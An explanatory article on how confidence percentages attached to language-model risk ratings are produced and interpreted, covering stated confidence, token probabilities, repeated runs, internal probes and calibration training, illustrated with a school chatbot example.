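# Confidence scores for each criterion in risk assessments written by language models: how they are produced and whether they are reliable

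## What the confidence percentage refers to

When a large language model assesses the risks of a product, a study or a plan against a list of criteria, it can add a percentage to each rating. This percentage is a confidence score, usually meant to show how likely the rating is to be right. People also use the word "confidence" for several other quantities. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025), a systematic review, found that definitions of confidence and uncertainty vary from work to work and that some works use the two terms interchangeably.

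A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a text. The user supplies a prompt, which in a risk assessment contains the instructions, the criteria and the documents about the plan. The model writes its answer one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the answer so far. After the word "Privacy:", for example, the token "high" might have a probability of 0.7 and "medium" 0.2. The software then picks a token, usually with some randomness, and a setting called temperature controls how much. The same prompt can therefore produce "high risk" in one run and "medium risk" in the next. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) explains that multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer.

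Assessing risk criterion by criterion means splitting the question "how risky is this?" into narrower questions and answering each separately. Suppose a school plans to give its pupils a chatbot that helps with homework. The school gives a language model its plan and the supplier's documents, and asks it to rate the risk as low, medium or high on five criteria: privacy, accuracy of content, effect on vulnerable pupils, security and human oversight. It also asks for a short reason and a confidence percentage for each rating. The prompt fixes the format, so the output is a structured record with the same fields for every criterion.

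| Criterion | Rating | Reason | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | High risk | The tutor stores pupils' chats and the contract sets no deletion date | 85% |
| Accuracy of content | Medium risk | The supplier reports tests in mathematics only | 70% |
| Effect on vulnerable pupils | Medium risk | Alerts about distressed pupils reach staff only on the next school day | 60% |
| Security | Low risk | Pupils sign in through the school's existing accounts | 80% |
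| Human oversight | Medium risk | Teachers can read the chats, but nobody has the task of doing so | 90% |

### How experts received one such assessment

In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment*, Gültekin, Lilja and colleagues (2025) tested a model with professional risk assessors on a real system, a set of autonomous forestry machines that was one use case in a project with 52 partners. They chose Llama 2 7B, a model small enough to run on local hardware, so that confidential documents stayed inside the project. For each request, the software retrieved relevant passages from a database of 33 PDF documents and added them to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. One of the documents was a finished risk assessment from the railway sector, included as an example of how to follow IEC 62443, a standard for the security of industrial control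 systems. The prompt templates also instructed the model to explain its reasoning and to ask for verification where necessary, to try to curb overconfidence.

Twelve safety and security experts, with 15 years of experience on average, each spent 10 to 15 minutes putting requests to the tool. They also judged a complete risk assessment document that it had generated. Seven thought the threat actors, main assets and attack scenarios were correct. Eight found parts of the document inaccurate, and nine missed information they expected, such as a description of the system or an owner for each asset. In the survey, none of them considered the document trustworthy. Participants were especially critical of the figures for damage potential and risk level, which seemed "inaccurate and arbitrary" and often had no rationale or one that made no sense to them. Even so, ten of the twelve would use the tool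 to support their own work, and nine saw a benefit in having it criticise an existing assessment.

The study recorded experts' opinions of the output and did not check the model's ratings against correct ones. Eleven of the twelve experts came from one company. Their verdict on quality may also not hold for current models, because Llama 2 dates from 2023. Their complaint about the numbers depends less on the model, because readers cannot judge a figure from any model without knowing what it measures.

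Experts have rated assessments more highly when people write them with a model's help. In *Privy* (2025), 24 practitioners wrote privacy impact assessments for AI product ideas, half of them with a tool that used a language model and half with a template-only version. Privacy experts rated the assessments written with the model higher on every measure of quality. *A Human-LLM Teaming Framework for Privacy Risk Analysis* (2026) formalises this division of labour. The model assigns preliminary values for the likelihood and severity of each privacy harm, and a human expert examines the evidence, asks for refinements and makes the final judgement. Like the head of the school, that expert has to know what each number refers to.

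### Five readings of one line

The first line of the school's record is "Privacy: high risk, confidence 85%". The percentage can be read as the chance that harm occurs (the harm reading), which would give the tutor an 85% chance of causing a privacy breach. Statisticians call an estimate of an event's probability a risk score. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, tested 17 models as sources of such scores. They turned US census records into short descriptions of individuals, asked each model a two-option question, such as whether the person's income was above or below $50,000, and used the probabilities of the two answer tokens as the score.

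The 85% in the school's assessment is probably not the chance of harm, because a rating of "high risk" already accounts for likelihood. Assessors who combine likelihood with severity, as the *Human-LLM Teaming Framework* does, could rate a leak of pupils' chats about their family lives as high risk even if the chance of a leak were only 5%. A head teacher who read the 85% as that chance would then overestimate it by a factor of 17.

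The same confusion arises with yes/no questions. In *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, Sun, Sun and Geng (2026) point out that a model's stated confidence, c, belongs to the label it chose. The probability of the event is c when the model answers "yes" and 1 − c when it answers "no". A "no" with 95% confidence puts the event at 5%, while a "yes" with 55% confidence puts it at 55%. Sun and colleagues argue that model confidence has a bad reputation partly because people mix up these two quantities. The conversion does not work with three levels, because 85% for "high" leaves 15% for "medium" and "low" together, and the record does not show how to divide it.

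Another reading of the 85%, the accuracy reading, is the chance that the rating matches the reference rating, which is the one a tester treats as correct and usually comes from an expert or a panel. This reading goes back to *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022), which trained GPT-3 to write a confidence next to its answer and defined that confidence as the probability that the answer is correct. In one example, the model answers 952 − 55 with 897 and gives a confidence of 61%. Since nothing about a subtraction is random, the 61% refers to whether the model's answer is right. The paper also separates uncertainty about a claim from uncertainty about its wording. A model can phrase one claim in many ways, so each phrasing may have a low token probability even if the claim is nearly certain.

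For the school's privacy line, the reference could be the rating that several data protection officers agree on after reading the same plan. *PIA-Bench* (2026) draws on 73 privacy impact assessments written by experts at federal agencies. A language model picked out 451 passages on privacy risks, 831 on mitigations and 95 explicit statements that the assessors identified no risk. The passages name risks and mitigations but don't give levels such as "high", so anyone testing the school's record would still need someone to assign the levels.

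The percentage could also be the share of repeated runs that give the same rating. If the school ran its prompt twenty times and seventeen runs gave "high", the result would be 85%. Papers call this self-consistency. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026) computes such a figure for grading students' answers, from runs at five temperatures between 0.2 and 1.0. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026), which concerns the risk assessment of merchants, a prompt calls for ten scoring passes over a written rationale on five criteria, each from 0 to 10. The output lines have the form "Accuracy: 8.2 ± 0.3", followed by a sentence of justification. The 0.3 is the standard deviation across the passes. It shows that the score varied little, but a rationale that deserves a 5 could still receive 8.2 ± 0.3.

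A reader used to auditing might adopt the evidence reading, in which 85% means that the file contained most, but not all, of what an assessor would want to see.

Finally, the percentage can refer to how confident the wording sounds. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) contains a prompt that asks a model to score the confidence of a sentence's tone from 0 to 100, without using any knowledge of the subject. Hedges lower the score, while succinct, decisive answers score closer to 100. "Privacy: high risk" would therefore score near 100 whether or not it was based on a reading of the contract.

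### Where the readings come apart

The five numbers may be close together on an ordinary line of an assessment, but they can differ widely, as three examples show. An assessor can be certain that a coin is fair and still put its chance of heads at 50%. If a school submits a blank document, a model can be correct in answering that it cannot assess privacy, even though it has no evidence about the privacy risk. A model can also rate a plan "low risk" in all twenty runs when the reference rating is "high".

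| Reading | Fair coin | Blank document | Same mistake in every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm (chance of the event) | 50% | No figure possible | Does not depend on the runs |
| Accuracy (chance that the rating is right) | Close to 100% | Close to 100% | Ought to be low |
| Repetition (share of runs that agree) | 100% | 100% if every run abstains | 100% |
| Evidence (completeness of the file) | Complete | Empty | Possibly complete |
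| Wording (firmness of the text) | High if put flatly | High if put flatly | High if put flatly |

Researchers throughout the literature distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty, named after the Latin word for dice, comes from chance in the world, as with the coin. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, uses the same example, in which no further context or training data would allow a better prediction than 50%. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more information reduces it. Whether a pupil will leave a tablet on the bus next spring is mostly a matter of chance for the school, but the school could find out where the supplier keeps its servers with one email.

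The border between chance and missing knowledge depends on what the assessor could find out. As *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes, someone who knew the full physical state of a coin could predict the toss better than chance, and the uncertainty would then count as missing knowledge. Researchers also disagree about how to define missing knowledge. *Position* (2025), a critique of these categories, considers a case with only two remaining explanations, each of which predicts its outcome with certainty. Suppose that on one explanation the school's tutor is bound to leak data and on the other it cannot. A measure based on disagreement between the explanations puts the uncertainty at its maximum, while one based on how many explanations are left puts it near zero. A third approach measures how far the case lies from the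 model's training data.

Under the harm reading, the school's 85% has to reflect both chance and missing knowledge. Cruz and colleagues note that even the best possible predictor would therefore often give low-confidence answers. Under the accuracy reading, chance mostly drops out. Once a panel has agreed on "high risk", its rating is settled whether or not a leak ever happens, and the model's doubt about that rating comes from missing knowledge. (Panels that disagree are a harder case.) An ideal assessor could be almost certain that "high risk" is the right rating and still have little idea whether harm will follow.

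For the blank document, a confidence score based on the amount of evidence would differ as much as possible from one based on accuracy. The scoring prompt in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* uses neither basis, and scores a firm statement that the information is insufficient towards 100 because it is firm. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar case. The researchers took 500 four-option questions from Indian medical entrance examinations and replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". A model that chose this option could justifiably report high confidence. The five models, from GPT-5 to the small open model Mistral 7B, varied a good deal in how often they chose it, and some kept picking wrong options with high confidence. Unlike a blank document, however, the questions still contained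 the facts of the medical case, so a model that could work out the removed answer had some reason not to choose "insufficient information". In a separate part of the experiment, the researchers kept the correct option and only added warnings that details might be incomplete. GPT-5 stayed at 82 to 84% correct throughout, and its confidence was slightly below its accuracy.

*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) varied the information given to the model. Missing information lowered the model's stated confidence by about 4.8 points, and conflicting information had no detectable effect. Such a small drop makes the score nearly useless as a measure of how complete the information is. If the score refers to the probability that the answer is correct, however, the drop could be appropriate, provided the model still gets most such cases right.

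If the percentage means how often the model would give the same answer again, it can be high for a wrong answer, because many models repeat their mistakes. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, drew 15 more answers to each question a model had got wrong, and called the mistake a self-consistent error if all 15 had the same meaning as the original. Among Qwen and Llama models, the larger ones made far fewer mistakes that varied between runs, but their self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. The researchers then tested a detector that measures how much the answers vary in meaning. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.88 at separating right answers from varying mistakes for one Llama model on science questions, but 0.46 for self-consistent errors. The drop follows almost from the definition, because self-consistent errors have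 no variation to detect. For the same reason, a school that runs its prompt twenty times and sees "low risk" every time can't use variation to tell whether the rating is wrong.

The problem persists in models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched that reasoning on and off in two sizes of the Qwen3 model and measured how often two wrong answers to the same question match. Suppose that eight runs on the privacy criterion give "high" three times, which is right, "medium" four times and "low" once. The most common rating is wrong, and six of the ten pairs of wrong answers match, so the measure is 0.6. With reasoning on, the measure rose in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.65 to 0.77 for the smaller model on a set of four-option science questions. Reasoning also made the models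 right more often: the share of questions on which fewer than half of the runs were correct shrank by a factor of about 2.7. A user of a reasoning model therefore has fewer wrong ratings to catch, but the runs disagree less, so comparing them is less likely to reveal the errors that remain.

### Why only the accuracy reading is a claim about accuracy

All five readings can be checked in some way. Researchers could follow hundreds of schools for years and count breaches. Anyone can rerun a prompt, compare a file with a list of required documents, or ask a group of readers how firm a sentence sounds. None of these checks establishes whether "high" was the right rating. Counting breaches comes closest, but a school may avoid a leak by luck, or because the rating led it to renegotiate the contract, and neither makes the rating wrong.

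Only the accuracy reading makes the percentage right or wrong depending on how often the ratings are correct. To check it, a tester gathers, say, 100 lines with a confidence score of 85%, asks experts to rate the same plans without seeing the model's ratings, and counts the matches. About 85 should match. This property is called calibration and is written Pr(rating is correct | confidence = p) = p, where p is the confidence score.

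A single line cannot fail this test. If "Privacy: high risk, confidence 85%" is wrong, the score may still be sound, because 15 in 100 such lines should be wrong. A percentage alone also doesn't specify whose rating is the reference, whether "medium" counts as a complete miss when the panel chose "high", or which plans belong in the test, so the tester has to decide. The choice of plans matters because, as Cruz and colleagues note about risk scores, one set of scores cannot in general be calibrated to different populations at once. Good results on homework tutors would not by themselves show that the scores are reliable for hospital software.

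Defining the number this way determines what to test it against, but it may still fail that test. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that a model's stated confidence is more closely related to its later decision to commit to an answer than to whether the answer is correct. The link with commitment remained after the analysis controlled for correctness and question difficulty.

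### The case for showing the evidence instead

A head teacher may reasonably object that she cannot do anything with 85%. If she reads that "the supplier's contract was not in the file", she can ask for the contract. She can also verify that statement herself, for this one plan, without a panel of experts or a hundred earlier cases. For a new kind of product, those earlier cases may not exist, and then there is no record to support an accuracy percentage. On this view, the assessor should report how much information it had, which the MIT AI Incident Tracker's confidence rating also described when it referred to the adequacy of the available information.

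Intelligence analysis and climate science have long experience of reporting uncertainty, and their conventions at least partly support the objection, because neither would express the completeness of a file as a percentage such as 85%. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the rules of the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, separate the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the basis for the judgement. Analysts express likelihood in fixed terms with number ranges; "likely" covers 55 to 80%. Confidence depends on the logic behind the judgement, the quantity and quality of the sources and the analyst's understanding of the topic. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. Under the UN climate panel's guidance for its Fifth Assessment Report (IPCC, 2018), writers express confidence in words, based on the strength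 of the evidence and the degree of agreement, and use numbers only for probabilities.

The best counterargument comes from the intelligence agencies' own experience. National Intelligence University (2024) described years of confusion over confidence levels, which an earlier version of the standard had required but not defined. Agencies then applied different criteria, "moderate" seemed to become the default, and senior readers asked what the levels meant. One analyst suspected that the agencies were trying to express "on one scale concepts that require at least two scales". Even on separate scales, however, probability and confidence are not independent. The university calls it nonsensical to forecast that one country will almost certainly invade another tomorrow while having low confidence in that judgement. Limited evidence should move the probability itself towards the middle of its scale.

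By the same logic, a missing contract should lower the school's 85% as well as appear in a note beside it. A complete file doesn't guarantee a correct rating, because a model can have the whole contract in its prompt and still misread the clause on deletion. The assessment should therefore name any missing evidence in a separate field, next to a percentage that gives the chance of matching the reference rating. This is close to what participants in the forestry study wanted. Gültekin and colleagues report that participants would have trusted the document more if it had explained how each element was defined and how figures such as the risk level were produced.

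## Asking the model to state its confidence

The simplest way to get a percentage for each rating is to ask for one in the prompt. This number is the model's stated confidence, which many papers call verbalized confidence. In 2022, Lin and colleagues had to train GPT-3 to write such numbers. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* reports that Tian and colleagues obtained them in 2023 by prompting alone. A school that uses a commercial model can now do the same without access to the model's internals.

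### From the prompt to the number

Suppose the school's prompt for the privacy criterion reads:

> Read the attached plan and the supplier's contract. Rate the privacy risk to pupils as low, medium or high, and give the reason in one sentence. List any document you needed but did not have. Then state, as a whole number from 0 to 100, the probability that a panel of data protection officers who read the same documents would choose the same rating. Answer in four fields: rating, reason, missing, confidence.

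The model returns this record:

```
rating: high
reason: The tutor stores pupils' chats and the contract sets no deletion date.
missing: The supplier's list of subcontractors
confidence: 85
```

The model writes the record from top to bottom, so the token "high" is already in the text when the model computes the confidence score. At the confidence field, the token "85" might have a probability of 0.4, "90" of 0.3 and "80" of 0.1. The software picks "85" (some models write the number as two tokens, "8" and "5"), and ordinary code stores it as 0.85.

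In this process, the model does not count earlier cases or calculate how often such ratings were right. The 0.4 is the probability that the model writes "85", not the confidence it states in the rating. Another run could produce "90" for the same rating and the same reason.

### Percentages, short scales and words

When models state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, they use few of the available values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models about 3,100 questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Three values made up between 78 and 92% of each model's scores, and no model used more than 28 different values. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 100 for 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 wrote 95 most often and was right on 85% of those answers. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) had already found that scores were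 mostly between 80 and 100%, often in multiples of five. The difference between 85% for privacy and 80% for security in the school's table may therefore mean very little.

Dai and Wang then changed the scale and compared the results by metacognitive efficiency, which measures how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. A value of 1 means that the scores lose none of the information available from the task. Averaged over seven models, efficiency was 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 20, about 0.77 on the 0–10 and 0–100 scales, and 0.70 on the 0–5 scale. For GPT-5.2, switching to the 0–20 scale gained only 0.03. Part of the difference may also come from how the measure works, because it counts a score as high confidence only above a cut-off. In one version of the measure, the cut-off is 90% of the scale, so only a 10 counts on the 0–10 scale, but both 19 and 20 count on the 0–20 scale.

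The models did worse with unusual ranges. On a scale from 60 to 100, their scores clustered near the top, and GPT-5.2's efficiency fell from 0.92 to 0.69. On a scale from 3 to 38, between 9 and 21% of the scores were clearly outside the range. Software that reads the scores should reject these values.

A prompt can also ask the model to state its confidence in words. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses a prompt with ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and gives a probability range for each. The ranges are necessary because the same word means different things to different readers. "Likely" covers 60 to 70% in that prompt, a much narrower range than in the American intelligence standard.

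There is little evidence on whether words work better than numbers. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested both on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*. Discrimination (how reliably right answers receive higher scores than wrong ones, from 0.5 for guesswork to 1) was 0.71 with the ten verbal classes and 0.68 with a single digit from 0 to 9. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.12 with words and 0.17 with digits. The two prompts also differed in length and other details, so these small differences don't establish which format works better.

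### Before the reason, after it, or in a second call

The model writes the record in order, so the position of the confidence field determines what the model can base its score on. If the field comes before the rating, the model is predicting whether it will get the rating right. If the field comes after the rating, the model can score the specific rating it gave, such as "high". If the field comes after the reason, the model can also use what it wrote about the contract.

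In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), models write out their reasoning, give an answer, analyse the uncertainty and then state a confidence. The researchers suspect that the written analysis helps calibration. A one-sentence reason in a risk assessment, however, argues for the rating, and an argument for "high" might push the confidence score up. None of these studies compares the two orders on the same questions. There is a strong case for placing the confidence score after the rating, since it is supposed to be about that rating, but a school or its supplier would have to test whether the reason should come between them.

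Alternatively, the software can make a second call, in which it sends the plan back to the model with the rating "high" and asks how likely that rating is to be correct. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, compared this with asking in the same call, using 100 trivia questions and two commercial models. Discrimination was 0.96 in the same call and 0.92 in the second for DeepSeek Flash, and 0.94 and 0.96 for Claude Sonnet 5. DeepSeek's second-call scores were also too low, averaging 78% when 91% of its answers were right. DeepSeek made only nine mistakes and Claude eight, so the differences in discrimination could easily be due to chance.

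In a second call, the model may become more confident in a claim merely because the claim appears in the prompt. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, call this suggestibility. A model with no information about an actor might give 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% to 1990. The researchers had Qwen3-8B judge ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions, one at a time. At most one answer to each question could be correct, so the probabilities should have added up to no more than 1. The totals were often higher, and they tended to be highest on questions that the model had answered wrongly. The scores in this test were token probabilities for "Yes", and the results may differ for written numbers.

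Wang and Stengel-Eskin's remedy is to divide each score by the total. The school could ask the model in three separate calls how likely "high", "medium" and "low" are to be correct. If the answers were 85%, 60% and 25%, the total would be 170%, and the corrected score for "high" would be 85/170, or 50%. The published method also accounts for overlapping answers and averages the result with the agreement among repeated answers. On trivia questions, it reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy by 0.077 on average compared with the best alternative. Dividing by the total suits three risk levels better than trivia because the list of possible answers is complete, but Wang and Stengel-Eskin did not test the method on ratings of this kind.

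### Rewording the same question

Meyer and colleagues also measured how much the score depends on the prompt's wording. They kept each model's answers fixed and asked about them again in two ways that ought to give the same result. One prompt asked for the probability that the answer was correct, from 0 to 100. The other asked for the probability that it was incorrect, which the researchers subtracted from one. The scores differed from those of the original second call by 4.3 to 8.4 percentage points on average.

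If the school checked only ratings with a confidence below 80%, rewording the prompt would change which ones it checked. In the experiment, between 4 and 9% of the answers crossed the 80% threshold. These percentages are rough, because they represent only four to nine answers out of 99 usable questions per model. Sonnet also ran at the provider's default temperature, so some of its movement may be randomness between runs.

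Dai and Wang found much smaller effects when they varied their prompt. Telling GPT-5.2 to act as a well-calibrated forecaster made almost no difference, and reversing the labels at the ends of the scale lowered its efficiency slightly. The results are compatible because Dai and Wang measured how well the whole set of scores separates right from wrong answers, which can stay the same while individual scores change. A school comparing this year's assessment with last year's should therefore keep the wording fixed.

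### What the number draws on inside the model

Researchers can look inside an open model to see where its stated confidence comes from. The model processes text through a stack of layers, and at every token each layer updates a long list of numbers called an activation. Researchers can read these activations, overwrite them or copy them from one run to another.

Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether the model computes its confidence when it writes the number or earlier, while answering. They focused on the line break right after the answer, which comes before the request for a confidence score. They copied the activation at that line break from a question with low stated confidence into a run on a question with high stated confidence. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed. The same swap one token later had no such effect.

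In a further test, Kumaran and colleagues prevented the place where the number appears from drawing directly on the question and answer. The output changed in about 10% of cases, no more than in a control condition. When they cut that place's connection to the line break, the output changed in about 21% of cases. They conclude that Gemma forms a confidence signal while answering, stores it next to the answer and retrieves it when the prompt asks for a number. They found similar patterns in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a model that reasons before answering. They regard this as the main way the models produce the number, but not the only one.

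The stored signal is also more than a copy of the token probabilities. Activations at the line break accounted for 38% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence, compared with 10% for six measures of the answer's token probabilities combined. But the average token probability separated right from wrong answers slightly more reliably (0.75) than the stated confidence did (0.71).

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) reports a less encouraging result. Miao and Ungar had three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answer each question 50 times and recorded the share of right answers. They fitted a linear formula, called a probe, to estimate this share from the activation at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimates correlated with the true shares at 0.80. Another probe predicted the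 confidence the model would state when asked only for a number.

Each probe corresponds to a direction in activation space. The cosine similarity between the probes' directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, 0 means at right angles and −1 means opposite. Because several directions can carry the same information, Miao and Ungar also compared groups of ten directions, which were almost as far apart as random groups. Their explanation is that the model's activations contain a good estimate of its accuracy, but the model does not use it when writing the number.

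They supported this by steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model writes. Steering along the stated-confidence direction raised Mistral 7B's average confidence on mathematics problems from 65% to 99%, and steering the opposite way lowered it to 23%. The researchers then used the accuracy probe to set a target for each question and steered the stated confidence towards it. The average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 35 to 3 percentage points for Mistral, from 15 to 4 for Llama and from 36 to 11 for Qwen. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) located a compact circuit that inflates stated confidence and improved calibration by altering it. Users of a commercial model cannot use either method because they have no access to the activations.

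Kumaran and colleagues found that a model's stated confidence is based on an evaluation of its answer, while Miao and Ungar found it almost unrelated to accuracy. These findings seem to conflict, possibly because the studies measured confidence at different moments. In Gemma, the confidence signal forms after the answer, whereas Miao and Ungar asked for confidence before any answer existed. They asked about the model's ability to solve a problem, and even when they requested both a solution and a number, they requested the number first.

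This also weakens another of their claims. They report that the confidence and accuracy directions became opposed when a prompt asked for both (a similarity of −0.63, against +0.26 when it asked for confidence alone), and they attribute this to interference from reasoning. But they took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The result is a reason not to request the number first, but it is weak evidence about a number that follows a finished rating. Neither study used long documents or risk ratings, so it is unknown how well the stored signal works for a judgement about a forty-page contract.

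### Is the number only imitated speech?

A sceptic can explain stated confidence without assuming that the model assesses itself. People in training texts often say they are "95% sure" or "100% certain", so a model that has learned to continue text will write such numbers where they fit and favour the ones people use. On this account, "confidence: 85" resembles the tone of a competent consultant's report and is unrelated to whether the privacy rating is right. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* describes research suggesting that models' confidence scores imitate the language of their training data.

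Someone who saw only the models' outputs would have good reason to call their confidence scores a figure of speech. The scores crowd at round numbers, and Dai and Wang found that 88% of GPT-5.2's were still multiples of five when they raised the temperature to 1. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller relative of the model that Kumaran and colleagues studied, is an extreme case. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, asked it 1,000 trivia questions. It gave 97.7% of its answers a score at the top of the scale, although only 57% were right. Its discrimination was 0.55, close to guesswork.

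Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, tested the argument on the training data of the OLMo models, which is public. For each question, they retrieved ten texts that resembled the question and answer and ten that resembled the request for a confidence score. They estimated which texts had more influence on the stated number by comparing how training on each text and training on the number would change the model. A ratio above 1 means that the texts resembling the question and answer more often had the greater influence. The ratio was 1.42 for OLMo2-7B and 1.16 for the older OLMo-7B, but 0.78 for the larger OLMo2-13B, which relied more on general text about confidence.

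The sceptic's account fits one of these three models better than the others, and even that result is fragile. For the 13B model, the texts on the subject had more influence on average than the texts about confidence, which is evidence against that account. The method also finds texts by shared words and examines only a few from a very large collection.

The swap experiment is the strongest evidence against the sceptic's view that the model merely writes a number that suits the style of the text. Pasting in an activation from another question shifted Gemma 3 27B's confidence towards that question's level, even though the visible text stayed the same. Evidence from Cacioli's small model also weakens the sceptic's argument. A probe on its activations separated right from wrong answers with a discrimination of up to 0.84, compared with 0.55 for its stated scores. The model's internal states therefore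 contained information about correctness, nearly all of which was missing from the scores it wrote.

Habit strongly affects which confidence numbers a model gives, and in small models it can outweigh everything else. In larger models the number also carries some information about the answer, though less than a percentage with decimal places suggests, so "only imitated" is too strong as a general claim. Hedged wording also has an internal basis. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) found that strengthening a few internal features linked to uncertainty made Qwen3-4B switch from assertive to tentative phrasing.

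### How training shapes the number

Many current models learn to reason through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. The reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and a wrong answer gets 0 whether it was confident or hesitant.

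Damani and colleagues added a term for the stated confidence:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence between 0 and 1. At a confidence of 85%, a correct rating scores 1 − 0.15², or about 0.98, and a wrong one scores 0 − 0.85², or about −0.72. Suppose that ratings like the school's privacy rating are right 60% of the time. A model that states 85% for them scores 0.30 on average, while one that states 60% scores 0.36, the highest average possible.

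The formula does not favour answers that are certain to be wrong and stated with a confidence of 0%, even though they would be perfectly calibrated. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states p, the average reward is p². This grows with p, so the best policy is to choose the answer most likely to be right and state its real probability. A logarithmic penalty does not have this property, because an answer with an even chance of being right would earn about −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0% would earn 0.

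The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the training also covered incomplete evidence, such as a risk assessor has when a contract is missing. They tested the models on questions of the same kind and on six other datasets.

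| Training | Right answers, same kind of question | Calibration error, same kind of question | Calibration error, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Rewarding correctness alone lowered it on the familiar questions, from 0.53 to 0.37, because the model's answers improved. A model that always stated 100% confidence and was right 63% of the time would have the same error of 0.37. The same arithmetic fits the other datasets, where the model was right 54% of the time and had an error of 0.46. Its discrimination was 0.50 in both cases, so its stated confidence did not help identify the mistakes.

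Adding the term raised discrimination to 0.69 on the familiar questions and 0.68 on the unfamiliar ones, with almost no loss of accuracy. An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large. If a school's model stated 85% confidence, its ratings could on average be right about two times in three. The experiment also did not involve risk assessment.

Cacioli used a method that takes less compute, training Gemma 3 4B on examples that already contained confidence scores. He set each score according to how many of ten repeated answers were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. His registered plan used only questions that the model usually answered correctly, and it failed, with discrimination falling from 0.55 to 0.51. Nearly all the examples had a score of 95%, so the model had almost no low-confidence examples to learn from.

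When Cacioli added the questions that the model usually got wrong, discrimination rose to 0.77. The model then stated almost only 5% or 95% confidence, and was right on 22% and 77% of those answers respectively. Its overall accuracy also fell from 57% to 50%. Cacioli made this second attempt after seeing the first one fail and describes it as exploratory. The first attempt failed because it lacked questions the model usually got wrong. A collection of model-written risk assessments that experts have approved would have a similar gap, so anyone who trained a model on it would need to add plans that the model had rated wrongly.

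## Computing confidence from probabilities, repeated answers or internal states

Software can also compute a confidence percentage without asking the model for one. It can use the token probabilities of the rating, repeated runs, the ratings of several models or the activations inside one model. These sources differ in cost and in the access to the models they require.

| Source | What the software needs | Model runs per case |
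|---|---|---|
| Token probability | The probabilities of the rating's tokens | 1 |
| Repeated answers | The ratings only | Often 5 to 20 |
| Several models | The ratings only, from every provider | 1 per model |
| Probe | The activations, and many cases with reference ratings for training | 1 |

### The probability of the rating's tokens

Suppose the model has written "rating:" and the next token will express the level of privacy risk. The token "high" has a probability of 0.70, "High" with a capital 0.05, "medium" 0.20 and "low" 0.03, and other tokens share the remaining 0.02. The software adds the tokens that express the same level and divides by the total for all three levels:

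confidence in "high" = (0.70 + 0.05) / (0.75 + 0.20 + 0.03) = 0.75 / 0.98 ≈ 77%

The same calculation gives about 20% for "medium" and 3% for "low". A single stated percentage does not show how the remaining probability is split between the other ratings. The calculation requires no model run beyond the one that produces the rating.

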